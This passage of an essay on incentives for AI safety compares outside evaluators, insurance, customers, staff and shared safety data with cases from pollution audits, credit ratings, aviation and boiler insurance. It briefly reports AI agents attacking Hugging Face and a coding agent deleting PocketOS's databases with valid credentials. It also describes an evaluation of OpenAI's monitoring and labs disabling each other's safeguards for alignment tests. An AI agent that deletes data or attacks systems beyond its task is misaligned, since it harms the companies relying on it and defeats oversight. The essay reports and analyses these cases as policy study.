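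Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, have the same conflict of interest. They used to charge investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too.

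By the 2000s, a bank packaging mortgages into securities could take its business to another rating agency if it disliked a rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. One cause was that the banks issuing the securities paid for the ratings. Another was that the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country. But an agency that corrected its model before its rivals did would have lost business to them.

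In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to such securities, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and regulators never set up the board.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when the checkers work for the company they are checking. In December 2010, Airbus announced a version of its A320 that burned much less fuel. When American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft the next summer, Boeing set aside the idea of an all-new model and chose the quicker option of updating the 737. The updated plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor at a time. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its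 pilots needed it.

The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated part of the 737 MAX's safety certification to Boeing employees. In a 2016 internal survey, which a congressional committee later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly forced their noses down, and 346 people died.

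Delegation was only part of the failure, since Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the software. But the case weakens the hope that a common minimum standard alone would protect safety from competition, because Airbus and Boeing both had to meet one and rivalry still affected how Boeing met it. The case also shows that access isn't enough, because the Boeing employees who did the certifying already had it as insiders.

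### Evaluators who depend on developers

METR's staff at Anthropic are in a better position than the Boeing employees, because the company they are checking doesn't pay them. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, so they can't own its shares or take its money, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's past assessments and says it accepted no payment for any of them, though companies gave it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either.

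Unpaid evaluators still depend on developers for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and OpenAI also vets Transluce staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company embarrassed by an evaluator may narrow the next agreement or not offer one. Gujarat's plants had the same power over their auditors when they could drop a strict one. There is no public evidence that METR has softened a finding for this reason, and its verdict on Anthropic's February report suggests it hasn't. But Gujarat's auditors also looked reliable until someone measured the pollution again.

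Goodfire is the hardest of the four to see as a check on OpenAI, because it is a company that will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but customers and rivals need evidence from someone whose main duty is to them.

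Refusing payment also keeps evaluators small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. Anthropic had compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, and Krell replied that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents they receive. Krell works in security and so has some interest in a bigger market for audits, but the difference in staffing supports his point.

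METR and Redwood ran into this problem when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI and had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than people. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

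Better AI tools might help a small team of evaluators do more, but the team would then depend on the technology it is meant to check. If the tools came from the company under review, a flaw that made the company's models unreliable could also make the tools miss evidence of it.

A pool like Gujarat's would deal with both objections. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their size, and a third party could use the money to hire and assign evaluators. Evaluators would have a larger and steadier income, and no developer could cut off that income after a bad report.

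### What the public gets to read

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first lengthy investigation inside Anthropic, appeared on 5 November. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also studied internal figures on computing power, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models.

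This project began before the October arrangement and is separate from it, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It shows what deep access can yield, but it doesn't test the new programme. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR's investigation of the year's hacking incidents is separate from both.

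METR's best guess was that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Both figures are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the scores, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

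Readers can do little to narrow that range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admits the public has to rely on its judgement more than METR would like. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, adding to the risks that worry METR.

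That argument is serious because knowledge about AI spreads quickly among rivals. It also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. But METR has the right to announce if Anthropic removed key evidence, so readers would at least know to trust the report less.

Earlier work at OpenAI gave readers less to go on. After the test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. The November agreements are better in this respect:

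- Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand one simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
- Transluce controls its own report and can disclose redactions that significantly affect its conclusions. But it can't publish any results about internal-only models.

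The restriction on Transluce hinders a race to get the technology right because developers' most capable models are often unreleased. A rival deciding whether to slow down would most want to know about those models.

A conditional pledge could still work even if the evidence is confidential. METR now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could in principle read each company's confidential evidence and tell the other only whether its rival was keeping to agreed precautions. Both companies would have to trust METR and agree in advance on what counts as careful, and none of the published terms provides for such a comparison.

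### What follows a bad finding

Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because the regulator could fine or close a plant. A second experiment, run there by the same researchers over the same period, shows how much that power matters. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) reports that roughly doubling inspections at randomly chosen plants improved compliance only slightly. The extra inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones officials targeted themselves, and officials rarely punished milder violations.

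Unfavourable findings about AI developers have so far led mostly to publicity and voluntary fixes. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness they found in its working safeguards, but the two organisations say they haven't verified this. Transluce will give its complete findings, including those the public can't read, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company. The agreement doesn't specify how the committee must respond.

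Anthropic's recent experience is more encouraging. Five days after METR published its doubts about the July models, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic cited its own forecasts, so it is unclear what part METR played in the decision. But a developer would have found it awkward to keep denying what a respected evaluator had just called plausible.

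Three state measures could give outside checks more legal weight. In California, SB 813 deals with approving auditors and AB 1405 deals with registering them. Illinois' SB 315 deals with requiring developers to have an audit.

As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems. Developers of certified systems would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek voluntary certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as banks did with credit ratings.

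The version of AB 1405 that the California Assembly passed in 2025 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency. The agency would publish information about them and take reports of misconduct. This would make it easier to find out who has audited whom, and whether anyone has complained. But registration wouldn't expose a false audit report unless someone could tell it was false, which usually requires examining the same evidence again.

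Illinois' requirement reaches developers who would never invite an evaluator in. Neither Anthropic's arrangement nor OpenAI's does anything about those.

Gujarat had already required audits and certified its auditors before the experiment, and its auditors still missed most violators. What improved their reports was a change in who chose them, who paid them and whether anybody repeated their work. The table applies those tests, and adds the question of what a bad finding leads to:

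| Arrangement | Does someone else choose the checker? | Does someone else pay? | Does anyone repeat the checks? | What can a bad finding lead to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | No | No | No | Fines or closure |
| Gujarat, new system | Yes, at random | Yes, from a pool | Yes, a random sample | Fines or closure |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | No | No | No | Higher borrowing costs |
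| Boeing's delegated certification | No | No | Partly, by the regulator | No certificate |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Yes | None announced | Publicity |
| METR and Transluce at OpenAI | No | Yes | None announced | Publicity; for Transluce, also a report to the board's committee |
| Approving, registering or requiring auditors, with no further rules | No | No | No | Depends on the law |

The current arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI improve on credit ratings in how checkers are paid, but not in how they are chosen. When a bad finding had heavy consequences, as with ratings and aircraft, companies had more to gain from a lenient checker. Legislators who attach penalties or legal protection to audits should therefore expect more pressure on auditors, and should decide in the same legislation who chooses and pays them.

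A lottery would be harder to run for AI than for factories, because there are few frontier developers and few evaluators qualified to examine them. Repeat checks would be easier to start with. Apollo, METR and Transluce already work with OpenAI, so one of them could redo a random sample of another's tests, with access to the same records and the right to publish any disagreement.

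## Making customers, staff, insurers and investors reward safety

An unfavorable report from an evaluator changes little unless someone the developer depends on acts on it. Customers can buy elsewhere, engineers can quit, insurers can raise their prices and investors can sell their shares. But each of these groups responds mainly to harms that would affect them, which are only some of the dangers of AI.

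If a company's AI agent deletes its records, the company suffers the loss and has a reason to choose a more reliable model next time. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this a product accident. He argues that market forces already discourage product accidents to some extent, because customers avoid things that hurt them. They do much less to discourage what he calls non-product accidents. If an AI helped someone release a deadly virus, for example, nearly all the victims would be people who had bought nothing from the developer.

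Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and found a similar mismatch. The experts judged AI users and the general public most exposed, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for acting. Users have some buying power. But a corporate customer with 100,000 employees employs about one in 80,000 people worldwide, so if it counted only its own share of the harm from a worldwide disaster, it would ignore almost all of that harm.

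### Did Ford prove that safety doesn't sell?

For decades, American carmakers cited Ford's 1956 safety campaign as proof that customers won't pay for safety. The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, repeats the usual account that the campaign didn't increase sales and many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell."

Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division and later became US defence secretary, put stronger door latches and an impact-absorbing steering wheel in every 1956 car. Buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard for $25. Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget to promote these features. Chevrolet, which belonged to General Motors (GM), surged ahead of Ford in late December 1955, and a month later Ford's top management told its publicists to play safety down.

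The sales figures don't show that the campaign failed. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that Ford's sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, while the industry's fell by 26.6%. Ford's share of new cars rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, an article on the car-history site Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds little evidence that the campaign cost Ford sales against Chevrolet. Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had barely changed its own, so keeping its share may have been an achievement. Some Ford officials credited the campaign with about 200,000 more sales than expected, an increase of roughly 15%, but the forecast they used may have been wrong.

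Orders for the optional equipment are better evidence. By Ford's count, one buyer in seven ordered belts, though another count puts it at one in nine. More than four in ten ordered padding. By comparison, only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. McNamara told Congress that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month. Even so, most buyers did not order belts, and Ford supplied the belts and padding at cost, so it could profit from them only by selling more cars.

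People who did want seat belts couldn't easily tell good ones from bad. Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956 and failed 26 of them, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options.

For a few months, the campaign started a race to the top. GM had said that it wouldn't offer seat belts, but did so within weeks of Ford's launch. The race faded when Ford gave up. University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) describes Ford's reasons as still debated. Ronan relays the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's claim that GM executives had pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes put people off driving. In 1957, with a new body design and no safety campaign, Ford's share rose further, to 30.4%. Safety evidently helped sell cars, but not enough for Ford to keep advertising it while a better-looking rival was ahead.

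Volvo has marketed its cars on safety since 1959, when it began fitting the three-point seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. This strategy has supported a profitable company for much of that time, but Volvo still sells only about 1% of the world's new cars. A company known for safety can also be tempted to fake it. In a 1990 Volvo advertisement, a giant truck drove over a row of cars and crushed all but the Volvo. The film crew had reinforced the Volvo and weakened some of the others, and Volvo withdrew the advertisement after the Texas attorney general objected.

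### What airlines lose after a crash

Insurance covers most of the direct cost of an air crash, but an airline can't insure against passengers who stay away. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found little or no effect of crashes on demand before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards.

According to Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, studies found that an airline loses 10–15% of one month's demand after a crash, or about 1% of a year's. For an airline with $10 billion in annual revenue, cutting the yearly chance of a crash from 2% to 1% would therefore avoid only about $1 million a year in lost bookings on average, which wouldn't pay for much pilot training.

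A later study of Taiwan found a larger effect, a monthly loss of about 22% for two and a half months. The true effects may be larger, because airlines sometimes cut fares after a crash to win passengers back. But demand for other Taiwanese airlines also fell, by about 5%. When an accident frightens people away from a whole industry, careful companies lose money too, although each is still better off than if it had crashed itself.

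Savage set out to explain why airlines don't compete on safety. Economic theory suggests that they should, because an airline known to be safer could charge more and avoid a price war. But crashes are too rare to show passengers which of two ordinary airlines is safer, and advertising a low crash rate reminds them that planes crash. An airline that cuts corners also saves money immediately and may go years before its record looks any worse. Passengers do avoid notoriously bad airlines, so their choices may enforce a minimum standard even if they don't reward airlines for exceeding it.

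AI developers face the same obstacles, with less evidence available. Customers can learn from ordinary failures, but they can't compare developers by their record of catastrophes, because no developer has one.

### What AI customers have rewarded

Surveys show that businesses worry about AI mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. In another, more than 90% of respondents wanted insurance designed for the most advanced AI.

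These answers concern errors that would harm the businesses themselves. They don't show that a firm would choose one developer over another because it tests more carefully whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, and a firm that slows its use of AI hasn't necessarily switched to a safer supplier. Showing that firms choose developers for their safety would require purchasing records that separate the effect of safety from those of price and capability. OpenAI can see its own sales and evidently thinks alignment helps them, since it made alignment a selling point for GPT-6 Astra.

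The clearest case of a customer responding to a developer's principles came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics said its agreement left broad room for military use.

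Within days, Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. The public had rewarded the company for a refusal that lost it a government customer. But the chart reflects recent downloads, and it is unclear whether the new users stayed or paid.

The timing also suggests that the public was responding to the dispute and not to Anthropic's safety policy as a whole. Only the week before, Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with weaker, conditional commitments, but this apparently didn't stop consumers from rewarding its stand. They could follow a public quarrel with the Pentagon much more easily than a revision to a long policy document.

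### The insurer that inspected boilers

An insurer can study a danger its customers don't understand, and it loses money if it misjudges that danger. In the 1850s, a steam boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Many factory owners treated explosions as acts of God. In 1865, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,800 people died.

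A science discussion group in Hartford, Connecticut, proposed selling steam boiler insurance together with inspections. According to Munich Re, the insurance would give owners a reason to let an inspector in and would guarantee the quality of his work. The group founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866.

Gujarat's auditors lost nothing by passing a dirty chimney. If Hartford's inspector passed a cracked boiler, Hartford paid for the explosion.

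In January 1871, Hartford's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to a *Scientific American* report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). That was about one dangerous defect for every six boilers. Two years earlier, Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* had quoted the company as saying that only one of the 2,500 boilers in its care had been damaged that month, and only slightly. Munich Re's *If it were just insurance, it wouldn’t be HSB* says Hartford's standards soon became the specifications for building and maintaining boilers.

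All of this comes from the company or its present owner, and none of it compares insured boilers with similar uninsured ones. Owners who volunteered for inspection may already have been more careful. The dangerous defects are still good evidence that inspections uncovered problems the owners had missed or ignored.

### Insurers are backing away from AI

Boilers suited insurance because they failed often enough for insurers to learn from the failures, and one explosion didn't set off others across the country. AI is harder to insure. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles roughly every four months, so insurers can learn little about next year's claims from last year's. Three developers also supply more than 80% of the models businesses use, so one fault could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon,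 quoted in aicentral's *The coverage gap*, thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that hits everyone using the same model.

Insurers provide most of their coverage for AI losses unintentionally, through ordinary policies that don't mention AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports an estimate that such policies account for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. Some people in the industry call its warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign.

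American insurers have started to remove this unintended cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes the standard wording most American insurers use, issued optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. WR Berkley went further, with an AI exclusion that the law firm Jones Day (2026) describes as "absolute". AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, but said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet.

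*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that by July, more insurers were asking regulators to let them use Verisk's clauses. Regulators had approved over 41% of such requests and rejected fewer than 1%, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (Independent Agent). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) says that exclusions have since spread through professional liability policies too, and that most policyholders haven't checked whether they are affected. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers evidence about AI risk, says few have bought replacement cover.

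Some British insurers, by contrast, now state explicitly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Cyber insurers, who cover hacking and data loss, have mostly not excluded it. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) concludes that a victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face could probably still claim on its own cyber policy, but the company whose agents attacked would find it harder to claim.

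Even insurance that explicitly covers AI can pay out little. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million cyber policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also describes how a coding agent deleted the databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. Because the agent used valid credentials, a policy written to cover intrusions might not pay at all.

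Insurance rewards safety only if the price or terms depend on how safe a company is. A blanket exclusion gives companies no reason to be careful, because even careful companies lose their cover. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests that insurers ask whether a named person is responsible for each AI agent and what stops the agent from going beyond its task. It predicts that companies with poor answers will pay more or get less cover.

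Trout and colleagues want insurers to use audits and test scores as well. AIUC's own business does this by writing a standard for AI agents, arranging audits against it and offering insurance to companies that pass. This follows Hartford's model as long as whoever approves the agent also loses money when it fails. But AIUC's customers are mainly businesses that build or use agents, so a frontier developer would feel the effect only if insurers charged those businesses lower premiums for using its models than for using a rival's.

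### An insurer owned by the developers

Trout proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. The developers would form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, so each would have money at stake in the others' safety and a reason to support strict inspections. He would bar a developer from meeting the requirement with a captive, an insurer that it owns alone, because the developer would just be moving its own money around. He doesn't expect such a mutual to form without a legal requirement.

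Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout thinks insurance reduces harm overall only when insurers' inspections and pricing outweigh that effect. His employer could gain from more AI insurance, although it didn't fund this research.

Suppose that in the earlier worked example, where the commercial prize is 100, a disaster also does harm *H* to outsiders, and the law holds the responsible developer liable. Against a careful rival, a hasty developer causes a disaster 14% of the time and a careful one 1% of the time. An insurer that could tell them apart would charge the hasty developer an extra 13% of *H*. Hurrying gains that developer 0.7, so the extra premium would outweigh the gain once *H* passes 5.4. Against a hasty rival, *H* would have to pass 84.

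The mutual would have to charge each developer for its own risk. If the two developers split the bill equally, each would pay only half the cost of its own haste, and the figures would rise to about 11 and 293.

The harm from a pandemic would far exceed any of these amounts, so correctly priced insurance could reward care much more strongly than customers do. It would also collect the money before a disaster could bankrupt the developer. But no insurer could pay for a pandemic either. Trout and colleagues suggest adding catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a disaster happens, and government guarantees. Both would make more money available to victims, but a guarantee would weaken developers' incentive to be careful unless they paid a realistic price for it.

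### Recruits who explain their choice, and staff who leave

Skilled researchers are scarce, so companies have to care what they want. Recruits have told rival companies why they chose Anthropic, and Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He thinks people underestimate this effect because it works through many separate decisions.

Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the essay on his blog thezvi, likes the idea but worries that rivals could misread the signal. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit in there, and may praise its safety practices for that reason. Rivals would then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. He adds that the effects are usually good, since a useful practice still helps when a rival adopts it because of a misunderstanding. But rivals will stop listening to recruits if they come to think that recruits are saying what their new employer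 wants to hear.

This evidence is also biased because only people who chose Anthropic deliver the message. Someone who preferred OpenAI for its pay or computing power has no reason to tell Anthropic that safety didn't matter.

Resignations are more convincing because the person gives something up. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI before founding Anthropic in 2021. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI the same year, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this put his shares at risk. OpenAI dropped such agreements after journalists reported on them, so in that case a departure helped change a company's behaviour.

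The largest display of staff power at an AI developer had little to do with safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days. Many of the employees stood to make money from a share sale that the crisis had put in doubt.

Companies can even turn a resignation to their advantage. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and called for a pause in AI development. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), the companies used his post to highlight their safety work.

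Staff may also lose influence as AI takes over more of the research. A developer whose models could replace its scientists and engineers would have much less to fear from a walkout. Employees would then be least able to press for safety when the systems were most dangerous.

### Investors and governments as buyers

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were warning about their own technology while preparing to sell shares. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Associated Press that the warnings seemed meant to win over investors. He said the largest companies could build a "moat" against smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest bets. If he is right, investors reward caution, or at least the appearance of it. But OpenAI also paused training that month, which costs more than giving speeches to appear cautious.

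Investors in aviation have reacted only weakly to crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman found that an airline's market value fell after an accident by much less than the total harm to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the average fall at $4.5 million, even though an average-sized airline lost about $40 million in bookings. Both figures can be right because lost revenue isn't all lost profit.

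Aircraft manufacturers suffered more. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that they lost an average of $21.3 million in value after fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and concluded that regulators and courts weren't responsible for all of the loss. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing far more, about $20 billion, but largely because regulators grounded the aircraft for more than a year and a half.

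Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however many people their company harms, which limits how much they will pay to prevent a catastrophe. Investors who own shares in most large companies have a stronger reason to prevent one, because it would damage the rest of their holdings, but they also profit if AI progresses quickly.

Spending on chips and data centres adds to the pressure for speed. Developers raise the money by promising rapid growth, and delaying a model gives investors a reason to doubt that promise, even though the equipment can still serve existing customers. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This suggests determined managers can resist the pressure, though outsiders can't check most of the cases.

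Cheap open-weight models limit how much a careful developer can charge for safety. Anyone can run such a model on their own computers, and the company that published it can't stop users from removing its safeguards. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both publish open-weight models, did poorly in the AI Safety Index. A bank might pay a careful developer extra for a more reliable model, but it has little commercial reason to pay extra for that developer's precautions against a pandemic.

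Governments have more reason than other buyers to care about harm to bystanders, because bystanders vote. In 1964, Congress ordered safety standards for cars bought by federal agencies, and the first compulsory standards for all new American cars drew heavily on them. Trout and colleagues want governments to use their AI purchases in a similar way, by recognising good private standards. The Pentagon did nearly the opposite in 2026, when it punished a supplier for insisting on restrictions. Governments can also decide who may sell in their markets, which gives them much more influence than their own purchases do.

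### How large the reward probably is

The reward for reliability may well fall in the middle range of the worked example, between 1.4% and 27%, where developers will be careful if they trust their rivals to be. Errors cost businesses money, and many businesses say they have held back from using AI because of them. Crash protection, like reliability, benefits the buyer, and Ford's officials implied a gain of about 15% from advertising it. That estimate is too weak to show where in the range the reward for reliable AI falls.

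The reward for reducing catastrophic risk is probably below 1.4%, and below that level each developer does better by hurrying. After a crash, air passengers cut a year's bookings by only about 1%, even though their own lives are at stake, and most victims of an AI catastrophe wouldn't be the developer's customers. Recruits and some investors also reward safety, but nobody has measured by how much.

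The ranking of the two is more certain than the ranges, because the thresholds come from invented numbers and a public disaster could change what customers demand. Of the rewards considered here, compulsory insurance priced by risk could do the most to make developers pay for harm to outsiders, but it requires a law and inspectors who can tell careful developers from hasty ones.

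## Sharing safety knowledge between competitors

If customers pay extra for safety, a developer gains by keeping its best safety methods secret. But a secret method protects only that developer's own systems, and a disaster at a rival could still drive away the developer's customers, just as a crash at one airline can drive passengers away from others. The disaster could also lead to harsh laws for all AI developers.

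The earlier worked example gives a rough comparison of these motives. Suppose both developers are careful, and one finds a way to halve the chance that its AI causes a disaster if it wins, from 2% to 1%, without losing time. On a scale where the prize is worth 100, sharing the method with its rival is worth 0.25 to the developer, because the rival becomes less likely to cause a disaster that harms both. Raising its own chance of winning by one percentage point is worth about 1, so the developer should share the method only if secrecy would raise that chance by less than a quarter of a point.

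If both developers are hasty and the method cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, that limit rises to about 2.6 points. So a developer gains most by sharing with a dangerous rival. But Stafford and colleagues found that rivals may respond to a safer technology by taking more risk.

### How airlines learned to share their mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had thought their approach clearance allowed them to descend immediately. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same airport and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

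The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the programme in April 1976. Its staff read each report, remove identifying details, send out warnings and add the report to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. NASA has received more than two million reports, though they can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report.

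After two crashes killed 340 people in 1996, a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to work out how. Its analysts took one kind of accident at a time, such as pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and listed everything that had gone wrong in past cases. They scored each possible fix by how many of those accidents it would have prevented and how feasible it was. Members agreed which fixes to adopt, divided up the work and checked whether the risk fell.

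As an example of the scoring, suppose one kind of accident accounts for 25% of the risk of death. If a new warning device can prevent 60% of those accidents and airlines fit it to 80% of their aircraft, it removes 12% of the total risk (0.25 × 0.6 × 0.8). A more expensive device that prevented every accident of a rarer kind might remove much less.

Since 2007, airlines have also pooled data from flight recorders and reports from staff. MITRE, a nonprofit, holds the data and shows each airline how it compares with the industry average, without showing it any other airline's records. The participants agree not to use the data to punish anyone.

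### How much of the fall in deaths sharing can claim

The risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, by the safety team's own count. The team added up the share of people on board killed in each crash, then divided the total by the number of flights. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that a simpler measure, fatal crashes per flight, had fallen by 65%.

Flying was also getting safer elsewhere. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra found that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 1.3 million passenger boardings in 1988–1997 to one in 2.7 million in the next decade. Matching that trend would have roughly halved American airlines' risk, which leaves a little over a third of the 83% fall to explain. The campaign also began just after some unusually deadly years, so part of the improvement may have been a return to normal, as with the salmonella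 outbreak in Los Angeles. But foreign airlines adopted many of the same fixes, so sharing probably contributed to the worldwide trend too.

The device that warns pilots of high ground ahead shows how hard it is to separate the effect of sharing from the effects of invention and regulation. A private company invented it, pooled accident analysis made it a priority, and the FAA required it on airliners. Sharing might have achieved much less without an inventor who hoped to profit and a regulator with power over every airline.

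Pooling data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will spot a problem or act on it. It didn't expose the 737 MAX's faulty software before two foreign airlines' planes crashed. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an American passenger jet collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times since October 2021. The FAA had the records but hadn't moved the helicopter route.

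Volvo says it let other carmakers use its patent on the three-point seat belt free of charge, and it estimates that the belt has saved more than a million lives. American officials estimate that such belts cut the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by 45%. Volvo kept its reputation for safety after sharing the design, so openness evidently needn't destroy a company's advantage. But the free patent didn't make rivals fit the belt or drivers wear it. The United States required shoulder belts in new cars from 1968, yet in the early 1980s fewer than one in six American drivers wore a seat belt. More drivers wore belts after states made it compulsory.

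### What AI developers share

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models. Each used its own alignment tests and switched off some of the other's usual safeguards to run them. Anthropic examined four OpenAI models, and OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

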